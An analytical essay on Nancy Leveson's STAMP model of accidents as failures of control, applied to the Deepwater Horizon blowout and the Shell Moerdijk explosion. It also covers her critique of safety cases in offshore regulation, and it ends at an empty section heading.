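# Nancy Leveson on Deepwater Horizon and the limits of safety cases

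## Safety as a problem of control

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon lost control of the Macondo oil well, about 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana in the Gulf of Mexico. BP held the lease and was responsible for the well's design; Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned and ran the rig. The crew was plugging the well so that a production facility could return to it later. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP and Transocean staff wrongly concluded from a test that the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed off the oil and gas. The crew then removed the drilling mud, whose weight had been holding the oil and gas down. Oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour without anyone noticing, and ignited when they reached the rig. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously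 injured 17. The rig sank, and the well released a reported 4 million barrels of oil.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who has spent her career on system safety, had examined safety at BP before the Macondo blowout. In March 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP set up and paid for an independent inquiry. Leveson was one of the 11 members of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's US refineries. After the Macondo blowout she was a consultant to the presidential commission on the spill and helped to write its report, particularly chapter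 8. In her testimony to the Senate's energy committee on 17 May 2011, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson (2011) described safety as a control problem, whereas engineers had traditionally treated it as a problem of failing components.

### Two views of an accident

In the traditional view, an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next. For example, water gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the pressure rises, and the weakened tank bursts. People who see accidents this way try to break the chain with reliable parts, spares, barriers between events, and detailed procedures for operators. Leveson accepts that this works well for fairly simple systems whose main danger is that something physical breaks.

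In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson objected that investigators have to choose where a chain of events starts and what links the events, and that this choice largely determines which "cause" they find. Her example is the American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the computer's code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these two events, but there are several explanations of how one led to the other. The crew skipped a cross-check. The approach chart gave R as the identifier for Rozo, while the computer required all four letters. The airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, and no single international standard governed the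 navigation databases. Each of these explains the sequence completely, so an investigator who stops at one leaves the others uncorrected.

Leveson's larger objection concerns accidents in which no component fails. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals dependably for years while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant that never opens is safe but produces nothing.

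NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs, software and engines were reliable, in the sense that each met its requirements. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they generated spurious signals, as engineers expected. The onboard software, following its specification, interpreted these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. Better-made legs would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact.

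Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accident causation built on safety constraints. A safety constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour needed to keep it out of a hazardous state, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when interactions among the parts of a system, including people, break a safety constraint that nothing in the system enforces. On this view, the problem with the O-ring on the space shuttle Challenger was that it did not control the release of propellant gas, and the problem at Macondo was that the rig's design and operation did not control the release of hydrocarbons.

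*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), which sets out STAMP in full, presents the model as an extension of older ones that still counts component failures, such as a broken valve, among the ways a constraint can be violated. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, an article Leveson published in April 2026, defines risk by the power of the controls to enforce the constraints instead of by the probability and severity of failures. The drawback is that engineers can compare probabilities across designs, whereas the power of a control has no obvious unit.

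### The control loop

STAMP's basic unit is a feedback loop, like the one between a thermostat and a heated room. The controller may be a person, a piece of software or a management team. It has a process model, which is its own representation of the current state of the thing it controls. This may be a few variables in software, and engineers usually call it a mental model when the controller is a person. The controller uses the process model to choose a control action, which it often carries out through a device such as a valve. The controlled process responds, and sensors or reports carry feedback to the controller, which updates its process model and acts again.

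Accidents often start when the process model and the process do not match. The model may have been wrong from the beginning, because of poor training or a software flaw, or the feedback may be false, late or missing. Leveson's example for the senators was an engineering manager who believes that a cement job has worked and therefore orders the mud removed from the well, which is a sensible order given that belief. This is why Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, dislikes saying that a person or a program "failed", since this assigns blame without explaining why they did something dangerous.

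Her testimony lists four ways in which control goes wrong, and an operator warming a vessel can illustrate all of them:

- The controller gives a wrong command. The operator adds heat when the vessel is already too hot.
- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires. The operator never opens the vent.
- The command comes at the wrong time. The operator opens the vent after the pressure has run away.
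- Control stops too soon. The operator closes the vent before the pressure has come down.

Leveson's later version adds commands in the wrong order to the third item and control that lasts too long to the fourth.

Control loops form a hierarchy. The operator controls the vessel, a plant manager controls the operator's work through procedures and training, executives control the manager, and a regulator oversees the company through permits and inspections. Policies and standards pass down the hierarchy, and reports pass up. Leveson calls this hierarchy the safety control structure. At Macondo it ran from the equipment on the well up to the federal regulator. A typical industry has one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, and the two have to communicate. For example, a manufacturer needs to tell its customers what standard of maintenance its safety analysis assumed,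 and to hear from them how the equipment behaves in use.

Each controller in the structure needs responsibility, authority and accountability. It is responsible for enforcing particular constraints, and its authority is the control actions it can take. Accountability depends largely on feedback, which shows the level above whether those actions worked. A safety officer who must prevent explosions but cannot halt the work has responsibility without authority. Managers can also hold false process models. Leveson told the Senate, for example, that some managers judge the danger of a major accident from statistics on ordinary workplace injuries. The structure also tends to weaken over time, because people take a quiet period as a sign that the risk has fallen and turn to other goals.

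In STAMP, "control" includes shared values, unwritten norms and self-interest as well as orders, because all of them shape behaviour. This broad definition lets STAMP deal with culture and management, which chain-of-events models handle badly, but it also makes the theory very hard to refute. Leveson's claim that every accident has the same root cause, a safety control structure that was inadequate to prevent it, is close to true by definition. STAMP is useful to the extent that it leads investigators and designers to questions they would otherwise have missed.

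### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Leveson's most detailed illustration is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands on 3 June 2014. Staff had replaced the catalyst pellets in two reactors and were restarting the unit, which involved warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. In *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) had no doubt that the direct cause was a reaction between the catalyst and the ethylbenzene, which Shell had regarded as safe in this process.

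The warming began at about 21:00. The operators thought it was going too slowly and twice added heat by hand. The flow of nitrogen was too low and the flow of ethylbenzene was unsteady, so some of the pellets in the second reactor stayed dry. The ethylbenzene reacted there with barium chromate in the catalyst, with no liquid to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots. As these grew hotter, a further reaction, with copper oxide, gave off gas.

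At about 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose past its maximum level. An automatic protection system shut the line to the flare, which burns surplus gas, to keep liquid out of it, but this also kept the gas in. Half an hour later the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control, and the reactor exploded. A separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed 800 metres away, and two workers nearby suffered bruises and second-degree burns.

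None of the physical controls failed, in Leveson's analysis, until the reactor itself gave way. The protection system did what its designers intended and thereby trapped the gas. The relief devices also worked, but their designers had not provided for such a rapid rise in pressure. One could reply that a relief device which cannot relieve the pressure has failed in any ordinary sense of the word. I

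n Leveson's definition, though, reliability means meeting a specification, and at Moerdijk the specification was the problem. Tests of each device against its requirements would not have exposed it, and a second, identical protection system would have shut the same line.

The operators look more culpable. The process crossed critical limits, alarms went off, and the Dutch board concluded that the operators were wrong to continue. In terms of the control loop, they gave a wrong command when they added heat and omitted a necessary one when they did not use the manual trip switches. Their process model explains much of their behaviour. Readings had fluctuated during earlier start-ups, so fluctuation looked normal. Their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They had no training in starting up the plant, and the control software, which Shell had configured for normal production,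 gave them little or no help.

The false belief about ethylbenzene came from higher up. In 1977 Shell had heated it to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and seen no reaction. Shell later changed the catalyst but did not repeat the test. The company also did not learn enough from an earlier incident at its plant in Nanhai, China. Dutch inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper, and they thought well of its safety management. The board found it worrying that the explosion happened at a company with a reputation as a leader in safety.

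The Moerdijk accident is good evidence that reliable parts can make up an unsafe system, but weaker evidence that investigators need STAMP to see this. The Dutch board traced many of the organisational causes without it, and Leveson praises the board for going well beyond a list of failures. She worked from its published report and had to infer much of the control structure, and she says her version almost surely differs from Shell's real one. Her analysis mainly adds questions that the report left open, such as why the flaws passed the design review.

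### CAST, STPA and the safety case

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), one of two methods that put STAMP into practice, examines an accident after it happens. Leveson used it for Moerdijk. Analysts identify the hazard and the constraints that should have held, and draw the safety control structure as it was at the time. They start with the physical equipment and ask why its controls did not prevent the loss. Then they work upwards, asking what each controller was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Next they look at influences on the whole structure, such as safety culture and changes over the years, and draw up recommendations. They aim to find every weakness in the structure, so they do not stop at a culprit or a single root cause.

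Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find ways a system could cause a loss in the future. They first define the losses and hazards that matter, then model the control structure. Next they ask how each control action could become unsafe in the four ways described above. Finally they work out scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions, which might involve a broken sensor, a gap in the software requirements or a manager with bad information. Engineers can start before a detailed design exists, while changes are still inexpensive.

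The best comparison Leveson cites from the process industry concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team studied its carbon dioxide removal system using HAZOP, the industry's standard method, in which analysts look for deviations from intended operating conditions. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, identified the causes and the remedy in less than half the time. This is one incident at one plant, and Leveson writes that scientific comparisons in the industry are only beginning.

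Leveson uses "safety case" in a narrow sense, to mean an argument, supported by evidence, for why a system is safe. An operator submits it to a regulator. The presidential commission proposed bringing this practice to offshore drilling, and that was the only recommendation Leveson expressed reservations about to the Senate.

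## The Macondo well as a failure of control

Leveson defined the hazard at Macondo as uncontrolled methane gas surging up the well. *STAMP Analysis of Deepwater Blowout Accident* (Pereira, Morgado and colleagues, 2015) stated the corresponding safety constraint, that oil and gas must not enter the well unintentionally. Three physical controls enforced this constraint. Heavy drilling mud pushed back against the reservoir, cement sealed the gap between the well's steel casing and the rock, and a blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed, could close the well in an emergency.

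The mud had to stay within a narrow range of weights. Mud that is too light lets oil and gas into the well, which drillers call a kick, while mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains away. At Macondo the mud cracked the rock on 9 April 2010. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP's engineers decided to stop at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*. The mud then kept the well stable for the next few days.

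The people and organisations above these physical controls had the following responsibilities and feedback, on the combined evidence of Leveson's testimony, the commission's account and the control structure that Pereira and colleagues drew:

| Controller | Responsibility | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transocean's rig crew | Run the pumps, detect kicks, close the blowout preventer | Pressures, and volumes of fluid entering and leaving the well |
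| Halliburton, the cementing contractor | Design, test and pump the cement | Laboratory results, pump pressures and volumes |
| BP's two well site leaders on the rig | Direct the crew and the contractors | Test readings and the crew's reports |
| BP's engineers and managers on shore | Design the well, write the procedures, oversee the contractors | Calls, e-mails, operational reports and audits |
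| American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade body | Write safety standards | Its members' expertise and objections |
| Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal regulator | Approve plans, issue permits, inspect and fine | Operators' applications and reports, and spot checks |

BP specified the work and other companies did most of it, so much of the feedback had to pass between companies.

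### From the cement job to the explosion

BP's engineers worried most about cracking the rock again, and they designed the cement job around that risk. They had the crew circulate about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, instead of the 2,760 needed for a full circulation. They limited the cement to about 60 barrels, pumped it slowly, and chose a mixture lightened with nitrogen bubbles. These choices reduced the pressure on the rock, but most of them also made a poor seal more likely. The short circulation also gave BP less feedback, because a full one would have brought mud from the bottom of the well up to the rig, where technicians could have checked it for oil and gas.

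A Halliburton engineer's simulations also showed that the casing needed more than six centralizers, the devices that hold it in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP flew 15 more to the rig but used only six after John Guide, who led its well team, objected that the additional ones were the wrong type, might come off in the well and would take ten hours to install.

Halliburton had better evidence about the cement than BP. Its laboratory tested the foam's stability twice in February, and the foam failed both times. Halliburton e-mailed BP the milder of the two results on 8 March, as an attachment and without comment, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP examined the figures. A third test, in mid-April, also showed that the foam was unstable, and the commission believes that Halliburton never reported it. The laboratory then doubled the conditioning time before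 testing the cement again, and got a result that was at least arguably good. That test normally takes 48 hours, and Halliburton finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April, just before the 48 hours were up. BP received the result six days after the blowout.

BP's team judged the cement job from the rig. As much mud came out of the well as the crew had pumped in ("full returns"), so the cement had not leaked into cracks. BP had prepared a decision tree whose main criterion for further tests seems to have been whether fluid was lost during cementing. None was, so BP sent home a team from Schlumberger, another contractor, that had been waiting to check the cement with acoustic instruments. This was the first flawed process model, because full returns show that the cement did not escape into the rock but give little evidence of whether it sealed the well.

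The Schlumberger tests might not have prevented the blowout. The instruments can find gaps in the cement around the casing, but they cannot examine the cement inside the bottom section of the casing, called the shoe track. BP's investigators later concluded that the oil and gas had come up through it. A bad result higher up might still have made people suspicious of the whole cement job.

The crew had received an earlier warning about the shoe track. Before cementing, they had to convert two valves there so that fluid could only flow downwards. The manufacturer specified a flow of about 6 barrels a minute for this, but the crew never got above about 4. The pressure needed to circulate mud afterwards was also lower than predicted, at 340 pounds per square inch instead of 570. BP's well site leader was concerned, but he and the crew eventually decided that the gauge was broken.

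The next job was to replace the upper part of the mud with seawater, so that the rig could leave. Mud weighed about 14.5 pounds per gallon and seawater about 8.6, and each pound per gallon contributes roughly 0.052 psi per foot of depth. Over the 8,367 feet that the crew planned to replace, this would reduce the pressure in the well by

0.052 × (14.5 − 8.6) × 8,367 ≈ 2,570 psi.

After that, the cement would have to hold back the reservoir.

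The crew checked the cement with a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the reservoir. If the seal is good, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. The crew bled off the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept building up again. They then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe running down to the blowout preventer. The kill line showed zero pressure and no flow for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe, which led into the same well, still showed 1,400 psi.

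The two pressure readings should have matched. According to Pereira and colleagues, the crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the blowout preventer supposedly pressed on its closed rubber seal and squeezed the fluid below. At about 8 p.m. BP and the crew accepted the test. In their process model, the well was now sealed and the 1,400 psi was an artefact.

The crew had feedback here, but nobody had told them how to interpret it. Pereira and colleagues note that there was no formal procedure for analysing the pressures. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) also identifies a lack of written Transocean procedures and work instructions at the well. *Changing Business as Usual*, the chapter Leveson helped write for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, states that federal regulations did not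 cover negative pressure tests. BP's plan of 12 April did not include one. On the day of the test, the well site leaders first saw the final procedure at 10:43 a.m., and the crew heard about it at 11.

Rigot (2013) argued in *British Petroleum's Deepwater Horizon Accident and the Thinking, Engaged Workforce* that the decision to keep replacing the mud was correct, given the information the operators had. I think this is too generous to the decision, because that information included the 1,400 psi pressure.

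The crew had a reason for their mistaken belief, but their explanation did not account for a reading in front of them.

The crew kept pumping seawater into the well. According to *Modeling the Deepwater Horizon blowout using STAMP* (2012), a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the pressure in the well fell below that of the reservoir at about 8:50 p.m., and the first explosion came at 9:49. Drillers detect a kick from changes in pressure, or because more fluid leaves the well than enters it. A crew that believes a well is sealed has little reason to look for either sign. The blowout preventer did not compensate for this because, as the Chemical Safety Board points out, it depended mainly on people noticing the kick and closing the preventer in time. The false belief that the well was sealed therefore disabled two controls, because the crew removed the mud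 and nobody closed the blowout preventer while it could still have kept the gas off the rig.

### Above the rig

Much of the safety feedback that BP's managers received was about the wrong kind of safety. The company reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Pereira and colleagues note that the Deepwater Horizon had gone more than seven years without an accident that caused a worker to miss work, and Rigot writes that BP executives were on board on the day of the blowout to give awards for this sort of record. Injury rates measure accidents such as slips and falls, and contain almost no information about whether a well is under control.

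More relevant information did not easily reach senior managers. In March 2010, a few weeks before the blowout, Transocean commissioned a survey of its crews. Reviewers found the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members they surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Leveson was surprised that accounts of the accident mentioned no operational safety group advising the decision makers on the rig. She inferred that either there was no such group or its role was too small to mention. She told the senators that in most other industries, a safety engineer would have been on the platform and taken part in decisions as they arose. Such an engineer might have asked what else could explain the pressure reading of 1,400 psi.

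The crew had little help from industry standards, and Leveson found none for cementing operations. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposals increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". The Department of the Interior often adopted API's standards as regulations, so federal law had the same weaknesses.

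The regulator, MMS, had conflicting goals as well as weak rules. It had sold BP the Macondo lease for a little over $34 million, and the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) discusses the agency's conflict between safety and revenue. Leveson made the more general point that a regulator can only spot-check whether companies maintain their equipment, and at Macondo the blowout preventer's maintenance fell short of the standards. She therefore wanted companies to be mainly responsible for safety, with the regulator checking that they used sound practices.

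Leveson also objected to the industry's habit of calling major accidents "low-probability" events. As evidence she cited 79 reported oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico between 2006 and 2009, "6 oil spills a year". But 79 spills in four years would be about 20 a year. In the commission's chapter, 79 is the number of accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which a crew lost control of a well and oil or gas flowed uncontrolled, underground or at the surface, or 5.6 a year. The commission's list has 23 such accidents for 2006 to 2009, nearly the same rate.

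Leveson's annual rate is about right, but her dates are wrong and "spills" is the wrong word. The corrected figure supports her claim that crews lost control of wells fairly often. It is weaker evidence about the probability of a disaster, because the Gulf had no major spill between the Ixtoc blowout of 1979 and Macondo. She answers that the severity of the consequences often depends on luck.

A long run of good luck can encourage drift. As drilling moved into deeper water, the standard blowout preventer became less effective, but the industry ignored many earlier failures and insisted that nobody could improve the design. Engineers produced a better one soon after the Macondo blowout. *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention* (Hoffman and Wilkinson, 2011) describes two offshore blowouts, only months apart, as "eerily similar" in their technical causes. The Montara blowout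 off Australia in August 2009 may have been a missed lesson, since a cement seal failed there too and Halliburton had also done the cementing.

Leveson's remedies address most levels of the structure:

- Drilling companies should put safety engineers on their rigs and involve them in decisions. They should also analyse each branch of a decision tree for safety before anyone uses it, and assess changes to procedures before making them.
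- An independent body, like the one that develops standards for aviation electronics, should take over standard-setting from API.
- The industry should police itself through an organisation like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident and whose reviews affect their insurance.
- The regulator should require a safety management system before it issues permits, and could delegate some technical checks to qualified engineers, as the Federal Aviation Administration does.

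She also called for better training, certification and accident investigation. The proposal about decision trees fits Macondo particularly well, because an analyst who asked what full returns could and could not show might have found the flaw in BP's decision tree before the cement job.

### Eight barriers or one control structure

BP published its own investigation in September 2010. It presented the accident as a series of eight failed barriers, which Rigot lists:

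1. The cement around the casing did not keep out the oil and gas.
2. The barriers in the shoe track did not keep them out either.
3. BP and Transocean staff accepted the negative pressure test although it had not established that the well was sound.
4. Nobody recognised the inflow until oil and gas were in the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig.
5. The crew's response failed to regain control of the well.
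6. The crew diverted the flow to a separator, which vented gas onto the rig.
7. The fire and gas system did not prevent ignition.
8. The emergency mode of the blowout preventer did not seal the well.

This account is strongest on the physics. BP's investigators compared several routes the oil and gas could have taken and concluded that, most likely, nitrogen had broken out of the cement around the casing and the shoe track had also failed. They also traced the gas onto the rig and examined why it ignited. Someone designing a better separator or cement test would learn more from this account than from a diagram of the control structure.

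BP's account is much weaker on why people acted as they did. Under the third barrier, for example, BP records that staff accepted a bad test but doesn't explain why they found the bladder effect plausible. The company had limited the investigators to physical causes, and Rigot complains that they recommended more procedures, training and checks. The commission's chief scientific adviser, Richard Sears, said that for BP the accident seemed to happen at 9:49 p.m. on 20 April, whereas in some ways it began in early 2009 with the well's design.

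Three studies have applied STAMP or CAST to the blowout. The NTNU thesis concluded that MMS lacked a regulatory structure capable of enforcing safety in deepwater drilling, and that BP "quite carelessly" changed procedures after MMS had issued permits. The commission documents such changes in BP's temporary abandonment plans. The plans of 12, 14, 16 and 20 April all differed, and there is no evidence that anyone formally assessed the risk of the changes.

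Pereira and colleagues found that many of the decisions behind the accident were acceptable individually, but that nobody saw their combined effect. They also found that the industry had moved into deeper water faster than its safety controls had adapted, and warned that the same could happen in other new oil fields or when oil prices change quickly. Their analysis covers the drillers, the rig's managers, BP and MMS in detail, but not Halliburton, so it leaves out the failed foam tests, perhaps the clearest case of missing feedback in the accident.

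In *The underestimated value of safety in achieving organizational goals*, a 2017 MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, Tafur Muñoz repeated Leveson's argument against event chains and used CAST to develop recommendations for managers. Tafur Muñoz wanted to show offshore companies that system safety helps them achieve their other goals.

The NTNU thesis went further and called the systemic approach "superior", since an event-based analysis might have blamed the people at the bottom and ignored everyone above them. BP's report illustrates that risk, but the commission used a narrative of events and still traced most of the mistakes to "a failure of management" at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Leveson advised the commission, so the comparison isn't clean, but the commission, like the Dutch board at Moerdijk, found causes at the upper levels without a formal CAST analysis.

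### What the control view adds

Macondo fits Leveson's argument less well than Moerdijk, where the protective devices worked as designed. At Macondo the cement failed and the blowout preventer did not seal the well. Sound cement would probably have prevented the accident, even with the same confusion in the organisations overseeing the work. Leveson acknowledges problems in the design and maintenance of the blowout preventer, and in 2026 she claims only that the accident did not happen "simply" because components failed.

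The control view is most useful for explaining how cement that had failed its tests ended up in the well and why its failure went unnoticed. A reliability engineer would ask for better cement, but an analyst using CAST would also ask why Halliburton's results did not stop the job, why BP's decision tree left them out, and who could have challenged the bladder effect explanation. Those questions lead to changes that would also help with the next defective part.

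Answering these questions takes evidence that investigators often lack. Earl Boebert and James Blossom could not apply Leveson's model in full in their book-length systems analysis of the disaster, *Deepwater Horizon* (2016), because some of the necessary evidence was missing. This is a practical weakness of the method. Investigators can sometimes recover failed hardware from the seabed, but they have to reconstruct a process model from records and testimony, and 11 of the people on the rig had died.

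All the Macondo studies also had the benefit of hindsight, so they do not show whether Leveson's approach can find a flaw before an accident. The main evidence on that question is the fertiliser-plant comparison of HAZOP and STPA that Kamran Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. Both teams had experts with over a decade of experience in their method, and both used only design information available before the plant opened. Independent reviewers checked the HAZOP results for gaps.

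The flaw that only the STPA team found involved a seal gas supply valve, which had to be cut off when another unit, the methanator, shut down. Both methods identified physical problems such as blocked valves, but HAZOP did not adequately cover missing logic in the automatic controls, missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, or operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation. Several of these resemble the problems at Macondo more than a blocked valve does.

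There are two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. One of the authors was John Thomas, a leading developer of STPA who wrote its handbook with Leveson. The choice of plant also favoured STPA, because the researchers picked a system in which HAZOP had already missed a flaw, so HAZOP could not outperform STPA on that flaw. A fair comparison would need plants chosen without knowing what had gone wrong there. In 2011 Leveson herself recommended that offshore companies use HAZOP more widely, as did BP's investigation team.

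## The argument against safety cases

The presidential commission on the Macondo blowout recommended that the US regulate each offshore facility according to its own risks, much as North Sea regulators did with safety cases. Britain had extended safety cases to the offshore industry in the early 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, describes a regime in which the operator shows the regulator how it identified the hazards and assessed the risks, and why it chose one control over another. The operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts the case.

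Leveson objected to this recommendation in the last paragraph of her Senate testimony in May 2011, and at length that November in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011). There she uses "safety case" only in its narrow sense and calls the broader idea an "assurance case". She makes four main claims: people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, a required process avoids this bias, safety cases have a poor record, and US regulators could not judge them properly.

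The most detailed reply to Leveson's paper is a review by Peter Wilkinson, a risk consultant, which has the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Wilkinson had a stake in the question. From 1991 to 2001 he regulated North Sea operators for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and helped develop its safety case regime, and he was then the principal "architect" of Australia's offshore safety regulator. He was also under contract to the US Chemical Safety Board as an adviser on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. The Board's staff visited the UK in March 2014, the month Wilkinson revised his review, and wrote *Response to Board questions regarding the effectiveness of safety case* (2014) about whether safety cases worked and could be used in California. Leveson also had a stake, as the developer of a competing method and co-owner of a safety engineering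 company.

### Rules about means and rules about results

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the two basic kinds of regulation with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over the edge. Under the goal-based rule, the owner could build a wall or close the path instead, but someone has to judge whether that is good enough.

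Leveson divides prescriptive rules further, in a passage of her paper that Leveson (2014) posted to the System Safety mailing list:

- **Product rules** require specific designs, as electrical codes do, or general features such as fail-safe design. They pass on lessons from past accidents, so that each project does not have to rediscover them.
- **Process rules** require a company to follow certain steps when it develops a system or analyses its hazards, but leave the design open.

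Goal-based rules, as Leveson describes them, set a performance threshold. For example, a certain piece of aircraft equipment must have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight hour of misstating the accuracy of its own data without the error being detected.

Leveson argues mostly for rules about the process developers follow, not for having the government design oil rigs. Her model is MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she describes it as requiring developers to identify hazards, track them throughout the system's life, and eliminate or control them, without specifying how.

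Wilkinson objects that real regimes mix the two kinds of rule, and that Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, said both were necessary. British goals are also often qualitative. The main one is to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which Hopkins explains as a duty to take any effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator must also state which technical standards it will follow, and the regulator can then enforce them. Coglianese, in a presentation on regulatory design for a National Academies study, called the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistent and misleading. The disagreement is narrower than those labels suggest and concerns whether a company's argument that its system is safe should be the basis for letting it operate.

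### Looking for evidence of safety

Leveson told the senators that a major problem with safety cases is confirmation bias. People look for evidence that supports their goal and often ignore contrary evidence. If the goal is to show that a rig is safe, engineers collect the tests it passed. She adds in her slides that people can always argue that something is safe, whether it is or not.

At Macondo, for example, if BP had needed to argue that its cement was sound, its best evidence would have been the full returns of mud. The failed foam test was in an e-mail attachment that BP had apparently overlooked. An engineer making that argument would have had little reason to look for the test, but one who had to list the ways the cement could fail might have asked Halliburton for its laboratory results.

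Most of Leveson's critics accept that confirmation bias is a real problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call it a credible objection in *Safety Cases*. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory of safety cases. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying research has shown that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

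Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, argued on the mailing list that "confirmation bias" should refer only to a belief that grows stronger because someone acts on it and experiences the world as if it were true. Leveson replied that psychologists do not define it this way. She is right about the usual meaning, and Ladkin accepted in any case that people may believe a long safety case because of the work that went into it. In another message, a list member reported no systematic bias among assessors in safety case regimes, and noted that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to these regimes and to civil aviation authorities. But this is one person's impression, and it concerns assessors, while Leveson is mainly worried about the people who write safety cases.

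Wilkinson answers that a strong regulator corrects the bias, which he says is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge to the documents. I think this works well against weak reasoning but less well against missing evidence. If BP had argued that full returns proved the cement was sound, a regulator could have pointed out that they don't prove this. But the regulator would have had to think to ask for the failed foam test if BP's argument left it out.

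Leveson also says that engineers must design safety into a system from the start and cannot add it afterwards by arguing that the system is safe. Habli and colleagues reject the implied premise that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They cite a method from 2000 in which the safety case is part of development and continues throughout the system's life. This is a fair defence of the method, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty about how far industry practice matches the published methods.

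### Whether a required process avoids the bias

In early 2014 the mailing list discussed *The Next Accident Awaits*, a *New York Times* article in which the chair of the Chemical Safety Board called for reform. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, argued that every regulatory regime is open to confirmation bias, because the developer always chooses the evidence for the claims it makes to the regulator. A company can show that it held a review or ran a test, but even beautiful paperwork often doesn't show whether the review was any good.

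Leveson (2014) replied to Chambers that a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias", because the company has to follow it and does not choose what to tell the regulator.

This is partly right but too strong. A hazard analysis does push people to look for problems. An STPA team has to ask how each control action could become unsafe, and colleagues can challenge the answer "it couldn't". But the team still decides which scenarios are plausible and when to stop looking, and a team that expects the system to be safe can make both decisions badly. MIL-STD-882 also leaves room for choice. In her slides, Leveson describes it as a set of tasks that a customer may or may not require, with a safety plan that the developer writes and the customer approves.

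Chambers's own safety case covered what the project had planned to do, what it did, and the evidence. Leveson replied that this was merely the final report everyone writes on a prescribed process, not what she meant by a safety case. Her reply removes much of the disagreement. If a regulator requires a systematic search for hazards and then asks the company to justify its choices, as in Hopkins's account of a mature regime, her objection applies only to the second requirement.

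Prescriptive rules also lead to disputes, usually about whether a rule applies. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to carry out certain risk reductions at Texas City after the explosion there. In a dispute over a performance standard for relief valves, BP's lawyers argued that the American Petroleum Institute had published the standard only as a "recommended practice", and that existing valves at most US refineries did not meet it. Hopkins argues that under a general duty to reduce risk, the first argument, a legal technicality, would not have helped BP. The second might have helped a little, because courts applying ALARP can consider current industry practice, but they can also find that a safer method was reasonably practicable.

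### Nimrod, submarines and accident rates

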